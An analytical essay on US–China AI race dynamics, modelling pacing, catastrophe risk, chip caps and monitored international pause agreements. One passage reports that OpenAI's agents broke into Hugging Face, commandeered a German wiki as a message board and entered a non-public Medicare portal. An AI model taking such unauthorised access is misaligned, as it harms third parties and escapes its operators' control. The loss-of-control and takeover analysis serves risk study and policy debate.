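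This is a good argument if its premises hold, but how far it goes depends on the numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that catastrophe is 50 percent likely if the United States finishes first at full speed, 40 percent likely if it finishes first after a slowdown, and 80 percent likely if China finishes first. Suppose also that at full speed the United States is certain to win. If q is the chance that a slowdown lets China win, the risk with a slowdown is

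40 × (1 − q) + 80 × q percent

which is above 50 percent when q is more than a quarter. If a Chinese victory meant a risk of 55 percent instead of 80, q would have to be more than two thirds. So it isn't enough to show that a slowdown would help China. Supporters of speed also have to show that it would help China a lot, or that a Chinese victory would be much worse.

### People who want speed for other reasons

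Many people who want the United States to go faster are thinking mainly about national power. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) calls losing the race to China "the real AI threat to humanity". He argues that during the Cold War, the United States could always close a missile gap by building more missiles. But a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, according to Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, whom Thiessen quotes. Thiessen's explanation is that better AI builds better AI.

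Others want more computing power. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Losing the usual state tax incentives would cost about 60 percent as much as the delay.

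Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* notes that one core theme of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is getting people to adopt AI, although the plan also treats advancing the frontier of AI as important.

These aims conflict with pacing less than they may appear to. Companies could build data centres quickly and use AI across the economy even if a rule limited the share of chips they used for capability research. Of the three cases, only Thiessen's point about AI that builds better AI clearly requires the fastest possible frontier research.

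### How far ahead the United States is

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at about four to eight months. In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in *America and China* (2026), published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying put pressure on Chinese companies.

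If the United States stopped AI progress completely, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up. That is longer than the American lead because much of China's progress comes from American work, and China would have no new American work to copy.

A company can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. It can also use algorithms that American researchers discovered, whether published or stolen. A thief could also take the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and have the whole system at once.

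Faster American progress can raise Chinese capability, because American companies can't yet protect their systems from theft by a determined government. The AI Futures Project therefore warns that China might get superhuman AI right after American companies do. A company that slowed its model development while quickly improving its security could have a larger lead over China by the time its models became very dangerous.

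It is hard to say how much of China's progress depends on copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with a tenth of the chips would normally keep falling further behind if it had to discover everything itself. Chinese companies as a group have stayed within months of the frontier, which suggests that copying helps a lot, but talented researchers and efficient methods could also be part of the reason. *America First*, an essay on publicly downloadable Chinese models, suggests that slowing American companies would probably slow progress on those models too. The essay relies on one researcher's rough estimate and acknowledges not knowing how confident he would be in it.

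### What happens if only the leader slows down

Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and never slows down. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × gap

where the gap is the difference in capability between the two countries, and δ is the fraction of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion. When the leader stops, diffusion is fast at first and then fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. If its own research goes at a constant speed, it catches up after

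ln(1 + u) / δ months

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies roughly 80 percent of the follower's progress. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the figure is 81 percent at the start, and the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, so Gan's model doesn't confirm it. Nobody has measured the real share, and 81 percent is the value it would need to have for a six-month lead to be consistent with a 12-month catch-up. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94 percent, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent.

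A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for much longer. It only has to progress as fast as the follower can through its own research, which in Gan's scenario is 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader could do this by using about 0.86 percent of its chips for capability research, far below the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose.

At nearly that pace, top-expert-level AI would arrive after 47 months instead of 18. So even if somebody will build it anyway, the leader can still greatly affect when. But the extra time would be much less useful than it sounds, because the follower would spend it getting closer to the frontier without any limits of its own.

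Gan also calculates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The middle column below shows this chance if the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches top-expert-level AI, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the rest of the world. The last column shows the chance if each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself.

| What the leader does | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both countries have to finish |
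|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research chips moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5 percent of chips for capability research, 25 percent for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Full speed, but with 25 percent of chips for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, all chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Waiting period before new models do research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |

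The bottom two rows are good evidence for one of the accelerationists' worries. When the leader is considered alone, the waiting period lowers its risk from 75 to 68 percent, and the risk limit lowers it to 65 percent. But when a rival is racing, the two policies raise the global risk from 80 percent to 87 and 97 percent, respectively. Most of the delay they cause comes late, so the follower can catch up when AI is most dangerous. Both then have extremely capable AI, but only the leader is under any restraint.

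The table is still poor support for going as fast as possible. At full speed, 67 of the 80 percentage points come from the leader's own systems and 13 from the follower's. A year's pause with extra safety research cuts the leader's part to 19 points and the follower's to 10. Shifting chips from customers to safety also helps a great deal, without slowing the leader.

The last column shows the risk if the winner can't or won't make the rest of the world safe. In this scenario, finishing first at full speed leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Making the follower safer would help most. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the year's pause would leave a risk of 47 percent instead of 94. A race at full speed would still leave a risk of 94 percent, because the leader would have had little time to learn anything worth adopting.

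All these figures start from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk at full speed, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The figures count only the risk of loss of control, so someone who mainly fears how China would use its power after winning would have to add that risk separately.

### Getting a larger lead without going faster

A country can lengthen its lead by holding its rival back. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, the United States stays ahead by tightening export controls on chips, disrupting distillation and getting democracies to adopt AI more quickly. In the worse one, the United States fails to do these things and Chinese companies catch up. Neither tightening export controls nor disrupting distillation requires American companies to develop their next model sooner.

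Gan's results suggest that curbing China's copying might do more than slowing its research. If China copied at half the usual rate, the leader could pause for 15.2 months before losing its lead, instead of 12, and using the whole pause would cut the global risk from 29 to 18 percent. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter would allow a 13.5-month pause and leave a risk of 24 percent. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost or whether either is feasible, and a complete crackdown on copying might also stop China from learning about safety.

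### Nine times the computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought accepts the safety case for pacing AI development and argues that the United States could do it without too much risk to its national security. He thinks people pay too much attention to how many months the United States is ahead of China, because its more durable advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power.

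Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of computing capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Wang's figure is seven to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one, equates that to a lead of one to two years, and estimates that typical safety demands would cost American companies perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A deliberate slowdown would cost more than those safety rules.

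More chips let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, close to the result of Gan's square-root rule.

Chips also run the finished systems. If American and Chinese AI were equally good, the United States could still put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Pacing could widen this gap. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine units and also uses half a unit for research. China has 0.5 units left for everything else, and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each matched the whole Chinese research effort, the ratio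 would still be 15.

Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not be slower. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one company, and a company that cancels a release can still use the model for its own research.

He then considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies stay divided. The AI Futures Project imagined this in an older scenario, when Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent. Parrack thinks each leading American company could use a small fraction of its own chips to match a Chinese research effort that used half of China's.

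That looks too optimistic for a company under a tight cap. A company with a fifth of all American computing power, roughly Google's share in that scenario, would need to use about 28 percent of its chips to match the Chinese project. If it were capped at 15 percent, the square-root rule implies that the Chinese project would advance about 1.4 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could respond by loosening the cap or pooling its own chips, but it would have to notice the difference in time.

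Export controls might also fail while the United States was going slowly, because the government hasn't settled on a policy for them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, and predicts something in between. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up with a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, so a year-long American pause would lose the lead. But losing the chip advantage would also hurt a United States that was racing, so the risk is at least as strong a reason to enforce the controls as to avoid pacing.

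The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, since it can't be sure how good China's best unreleased models are. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies can speed up again if China gets too close. Brose would presumably say that by then it could be too late.

In Gan's model, the leader still reaches top-expert-level AI first, in month 39.6, even if it waits for three years and the follower overtakes it. The follower slows down once it is in front, because it has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow.

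How long the lead would last depends heavily on the follower's research speed. Gan's figure of 13 percent of the leader's speed is much lower than Parrack's figures suggest. If a leading American company does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese company's speed is about 53 percent of the American one's. Gan reports that a follower at 42 percent would catch up with a stopped leader in 7.6 months, and one at 71 percent in 6. On Parrack's estimate, then, a complete American halt would use up the lead in six or seven months rather than a year. The difference would matter much less for pacing that keeps some research going.

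### Whether American developers are more careful

After the events of 2026, it is hard to assume that American AI developers will be careful. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki that summer to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Parrack notes that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents.

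The incidents show some accountability, because OpenAI told the people affected and journalists could write about it. A Chinese company might have had similar accidents without anyone abroad hearing of them. A comparison of known incidents is therefore very weak evidence of which country's developers are more careful, though it is somewhat better evidence of whose developers are easier to watch.

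If American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, speed might also reduce that advantage. They are racing one another as well as China, and a company that thinks a two-month delay would put it too far behind will be tempted to shorten its safety testing. Aschenbrenner himself fears a tight race partly because he worries that democracies would cut safety testing short too.

### Saving the lead for later

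Using a lead to make time for safety work means slowing down. Accelerationists who argue for this therefore agree with supporters of pacing that American companies should go slower at some point, but disagree about when.

Waiting to slow down makes sense if safety research will be much more productive later, or if going slowly now would use up time that the country will need more in a year or two. The AI Futures Project is confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI fully automates software engineering. Some of its members think that doing so now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

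They also give reasons not to rely on waiting. The government might change its mind, or AI might go well beyond the agreed level while people are still arguing about whether it has reached it. Companies that have practised a mild slowdown will be better at a severe one. A lead gained now also can't be counted on later. If China can steal the newest models, three more months of American progress may add almost nothing to the time available later.

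Someone would also have to make every leading American company slow down at the same time. Otherwise, a company that stopped to work on safety would lose its place to the next American one. A national lead is useful for safety only if a rule, or an agreement between companies, makes them use that lead to work on safety.

### What the winner would win

*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of a race to say what happens after they win. If the United States builds human-level AI a year or two before China and then lets China catch up, it gains little that lasts. To make the victory permanent, it would have to stop China from building such AI at all, by persuasion, sabotage or force. Gan's middle column relies on the unstated assumption that the winner succeeds in doing something like this.

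A government that is behind in the AI race might act against the leader before the race ends. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that pushing to win is a serious blunder even if American superintelligence is certain to stay under control. It asks readers to imagine that China is ahead by a distance American officials can't determine. The American government might well consider attacking before the gap became permanent. If Brose is right that nobody can recover from falling behind, China has the same reason to act against the United States.

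Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that a slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military dominance, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

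Grace similarly objects that the AI itself may win such a race. An AI system that will probably destroy its makers is worthless to them, whether they are Chinese or American. In her view, no deep economic force pushes people to build one, though they might do so by mistake.

This is the most important objection to racing for the sake of safety, but its strength depends on how likely developers are to lose control. If anyone who goes at full speed has a 75 percent chance of losing control, being first mostly determines whose AI takes over. If the chance is 2 percent, who wins could easily matter more than how fast they go. Governments will also act on their own estimates of the risk, so a Chinese government that thinks it is 2 percent will keep going even if it is actually 75 percent.

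In 2025, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued against racing. They discuss cooperation, enforcement and deterrence, and, as Gan notes, recognise that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A threat that keeps a rival from building superintelligence today may therefore stop working in a few years. That weakens deterrence as a replacement for racing, and also means a country that wins the race can't rely on threats to keep its rivals behind.

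It is unclear whether a larger American lead would make cooperation easier. Anthropic thinks the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if America has defended its advantage in computing power. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to pace AI if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. Both could be right if the lead is large enough to give China a reason to negotiate and the United States is willing to give up some of that lead.

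## Slowing down together: companies and countries

Two rivals who both fear a catastrophe may each prefer that both slow down, and still race. Whether they race depends on what each would gain by racing while the other holds back, and on what each expects the other to do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each side does best by doing what the other does. Both sides racing and both holding back are then stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

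Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Given those risks, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much each country values the outcomes in which people survive, and he puts no numbers on those.

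Suppose a country values extinction at 0, survival under its own leadership at 1, and survival under its rival's leadership at v. If neither country rushes, the resulting world is worth the average of 1 and v. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives each outcome's expected value to that country.

| | Rival-led world worth half as much (v = 0.5) | Rival-led world worth nothing (v = 0) |
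|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| This country rushes alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| The rival rushes alone | 0.2 | 0 |

When v, the value a country places on a rival-led world, is 0.5, a country whose rival holds back does worse by rushing (0.5) than by holding back too (0.675), so the game is a stag hunt. When v is 0, the country does better by rushing (0.5 against 0.45), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The switch comes at v = 1/9, so with Carlsmith's risks the game is a prisoner's dilemma only for a country that considers a rival-led world nearly as bad as extinction.

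A stag hunt can still end in a race. When v is 0.5, holding back is better for a country only if it thinks its rival is at least 46 percent likely to hold back too. When v is 0.2, that threshold is 84 percent. A government that publicly says its rival is certain to race may therefore cause a race.

Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second country in the race adds its own danger. If the two countries' systems fail independently, the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. When v is 0.5, joining the race is then worth 0.15 and staying out 0.2, so each country should hold back regardless of what the other does.

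False beliefs can prevent mutual restraint. For example, a government might think the risk is zero and that it has a 60 percent chance of winning. With v at 0.5, it values a race at 0.8 and mutual restraint at 0.75, so it wouldn't sign an agreement even if it trusted its rival completely. One such government is enough to cause a race, because the other will expect it to rush, and in a stag hunt the best reply is to rush too, even for a government that understands the danger. Evidence of danger could therefore achieve some of what a treaty would, if both governments believed it.

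### A race among companies

Carlsmith is more optimistic about companies within one country, because their government can bind all of them at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much that could matter.

In the model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their chips for capability research and use 5 percent for safety. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning against that rival by about 2.5.

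Each company then asks how much danger another month of delay would have to remove to be worth it. The answer, as a cut in cumulative hazard, is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (7.5 percent a month) and π is the prize's share of total value. For three companies, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set the same research share for everyone, delay would cost nobody their place, and the industry would accept another month for a cut of only 0.25 percent.

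| | Chips used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company that slows down alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. A voluntary promise by all three companies wouldn't last, since each would gain by breaking it.

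More companies make the race faster. With two companies, each uses 11 percent of its chips for capability research, and the risk is 53 percent. With four, each puts every chip it doesn't need for safety into capability research, and the risk is 81 percent.

Gan also considers the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed. If every company raised its safety share to 25 percent, the companies would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would cut the risk to 4 percent. Companies would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice they would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

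The finding that a common rule beats solo restraint is more convincing than the exact figures. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would use 50 percent of their chips for research, which builds in a strong reward for speed. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 points rather than 69. The calculation also counts only the companies' own interests and leaves out foreign competitors. At a research share of 0.06 percent, the rival country in Gan's other model would take the lead after about 13.6 months.

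### An agreement when either country can cheat

No higher authority can enforce a common rule on governments, so an agreement between countries has to be worth keeping for each of them. Gan models a leader and a follower that agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either can secretly restart capability research, which Gan calls a breakout.

Suppose two rival countries each value survival at 1 and full control of the future at another 4. Each expects full control if it alone advances, none if only its rival does, and half if both make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If both advance,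 each gets 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so an agreement without monitoring would collapse.

Monitoring works by giving the other side a chance to find the secret programme and restart its own in time. A country caught cheating gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, so it has no reason to cheat if the chance of getting caught is at least 32 percent. That requires

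m · w ≥ 0.383

where m is the average rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, per month, and w is the response window, the number of months before a response comes too late. At the start the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so m has to be at least 0.032.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation adds only 1.5 over a race, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. The window therefore has to be at least 6.89 months. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner, and the window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. It falls below the 6.89-month minimum at month 18.9, although neither country has broken any rule or gained any ground.

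| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower verifiably does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer and so more valuable to both sides. At half the monitoring cost, the limit is the length of the pause, because a side that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

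A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, so deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, that is more than either country would pay. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin. When two countries have equal chips and equal capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. Cooperation between them can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months, but it can't start if six months is enough.

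Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how much governments value control of the future. If control were worth less than twice as much as survival, instead of four times as much, each country would do better to pause whatever its rival did, and the agreement would need no monitoring to deter cheating.

Whether cooperation can hold also depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. With the risks from Gan's takeoff model, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, cooperation can hold for only about three days, because the countries gain too little from it to justify the monitoring.

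Even when deterrence works in theory, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it, so few governments would be reassured. A pause that lasts can greatly reduce the risk, but this depends on whether the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. If it does, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the global risk from 80 to 7 percent. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

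### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed scenario for such an agreement. The project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Once both countries have declared their chips and opened them to inspection, they let companies keep improving AI in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate in each country. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling, at roughly the level of the best human experts. They then use huge numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment, inside data centres built to contain them even if they turn out to be hostile. The pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

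Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that making companies publish how they train their models would improve safety research and let outsiders spot dangerous practices. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which he wants because he doesn't think a few companies or one government should control the most capable systems.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why the designers didn't ask for a much longer halt. Arms agreements break down over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Inspectors would find perhaps 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest might reach a decisive advantage in somewhat over a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find.

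Gan's baseline agreement fails long before the end of Plan A's five-year pause, but the comparison is too harsh because Gan assumes that a cheating country has a full-sized programme. A country with only 1.5 percent of its chips hidden could put all of them into research and still, by Gan's square-root rule, go only about 17 percent as fast as it would with half of its chips. Finding the chips therefore helps more than Gan's monitoring rate captures, but it gives no protection against a country that openly leaves the agreement and takes its declared chips.

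Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the plan could work without trust in the way its designers intend. Each country would still have to trust the original chip counts, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, according to the project's own assessment. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor everyone's chips, but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. That seems a serious gap, since both governments would have to agree repeatedly on how much danger is acceptable in order to raise the ceiling.

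Plan A's designers put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo. Even if it happened, he would expect about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. In the scenario, little of importance happens until the deal with China, but Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about that order. He told Lawfare in August that serious American rules should probably come first, because they are easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

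### A halt that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, wants a stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A council led by the United States and China would govern it, and other countries would join in response to benefits and pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and a deal between only the two countries perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up.

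The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations. That is a low limit, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

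Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more capable general-purpose AI. They dislike doing so but see no alternative, because better methods would otherwise keep raising what a training run of the permitted size can achieve, and a breakthrough could do so without warning. Inspectors would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. This might be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

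This is almost the opposite of Plan A's approach, which is to publish research. A successful ban would give cheaters fewer new methods to use, but it would also prevent the world from building the expert-level AI systems that Plan A relies on to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on them, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help. Among other conditions for lifting the restrictions, they would require alignment researchers to have a years-long record of success. They accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary.

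Under the draft agreement, countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt their AI projects. Because the draft lets chips remain in use, a country that openly broke the rules could build prohibited AI quickly. Dismantling the chips and chip factories might make this take a decade or more, but people would also lose today's AI.

Scher and colleagues thought their terms would be sufficient if governments adopted them in November 2025. They warned that once existing models could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use AI, which requires more intrusive inspection. Companies have since moved a long way towards that point, so an agreement signed now would probably have to be stricter than their draft.

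### What the United States and China have agreed

Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. The U.S. and Chinese governments had just held their first AI dialogue when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments set up a regular forum at that summit to discuss risks and benefits, which was to meet again by November. They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

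The United States and China may not even have settled on a name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's State Council called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

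The reported terms include no limit on the pace of AI development and no inspections. An incident channel could still be useful, because a government that notices something alarming can ask about it before assuming the worst. Regular talks could also make each side more confident that the other would hold back, which cooperation in a stag hunt requires, but neither the channel nor the talks would expose a secret programme.

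Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips. In Gan's game, such limits keep the follower slow, which gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. But they may also convince the follower that it would do badly in a race, and no better under an agreement that preserves the same balance of power. If the follower expects 40 percent of the control instead of half, a breakout becomes so tempting that cooperation can hold only until month 2.9.

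## What waiting costs

A pandemic or a nuclear war could happen during a slowdown, so delay may add to existential risk even while it makes AI safer. About 60 million people also die each year, and advanced AI might save many of them if it arrived sooner. Estimates of existential risk don't include these deaths, so someone could be certain that a slowdown makes extinction less likely and still think it isn't worth the lives lost.

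### Other disasters during a delay

Safe superintelligence might help people prevent wars and stop engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at 10 percent a century, or 0.1 percent a year, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 percent a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same yearly rate in their illustration. Even if superintelligence would remove all of this non-AI risk at once, a year of delay only has to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to lower existential risk overall. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for the first few years, though maybe not for decades.

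Waiting a year could add less than 0.1 points of risk, because the years just after superintelligence arrives may be dangerous too, and people could use weaker AI tools to reduce other risks while they wait. It could also add more, because AI may make biological weapons easier to develop, and people may not be able to improve the defences as quickly.

If the background danger were 1 percent a year, each year of delay would have to remove at least one percentage point of AI risk to be worthwhile. In Gan's main example, the first year of a pause removes 35 points, so it would still be well worth it. A tenth year wouldn't be, because by then research would have almost no AI risk left to remove.

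This is why Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who want restraint even if the risk from AI is 1 percent or less, or who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Another year of waiting would remove 2 percentage points when the risk is 20 percent, but only 0.1 points when it is 1 percent, about enough to offset the risk of other disasters during that year. Once AI risk fell below about 1 percent, further waiting would make humanity less safe.

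### Who enforces the slowdown

Carlsmith worries more about concentrated power, but he sees little problem with regulation inside one country. An AI regulator could approve models without controlling them, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any.

Regulating AI is much harder to separate from developing it when countries are involved, because the United States and China have no neutral body that both would trust with their secret algorithms. They might merge their AI development into one project, or one country might gain enough military power to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, whoever decides what others may build would also control the most capable AI.

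Research on algorithms makes this worse because it is hard to monitor. To be highly confident that nobody was doing it in secret, governments would need a degree of surveillance that Carlsmith finds "extremely scary in itself". If a government used that surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, the slowdown would have caused the kind of permanent loss of control it was supposed to prevent.

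*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) raises similar fears about the enforcement apparatus. It adds that a national pause that exempted the armed forces could move AI work into military projects, which have less democratic oversight and may do worse safety work. An international ban without the exemption might avoid this, if countries could verify compliance.

Critics reply that governments already restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without creating a world dictatorship, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This is a good answer for a limit on computing power that lasts a few years, but it is less convincing for a ban lasting decades, because the computing power needed to build dangerous AI would keep falling.

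A race could also concentrate power, if one company or government reached superintelligence well before everyone else. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown might give people time to protect checks and balances, but he doesn't claim to know whether it would make concentration of power more or less likely overall. His concern that a slowdown could concentrate power is a much better argument against a single world project, or against one country imposing restraint by force, than against a cap on research chips.

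### Backlash, and bans that never end

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes even though nobody paused, people may stop listening to them. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. AI companies might unite against their critics, play down the risks and sideline safety researchers, and some campaigners might turn to violence. He also mentions the overhang problem.

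He gives no probabilities for these, and several items on the list are ways a pause could fail, not necessarily ways it could do harm. The worry about companies closing ranks also looks weaker than it did when he published the paper in early 2026, now that Amodei and Altman say they support pacing.

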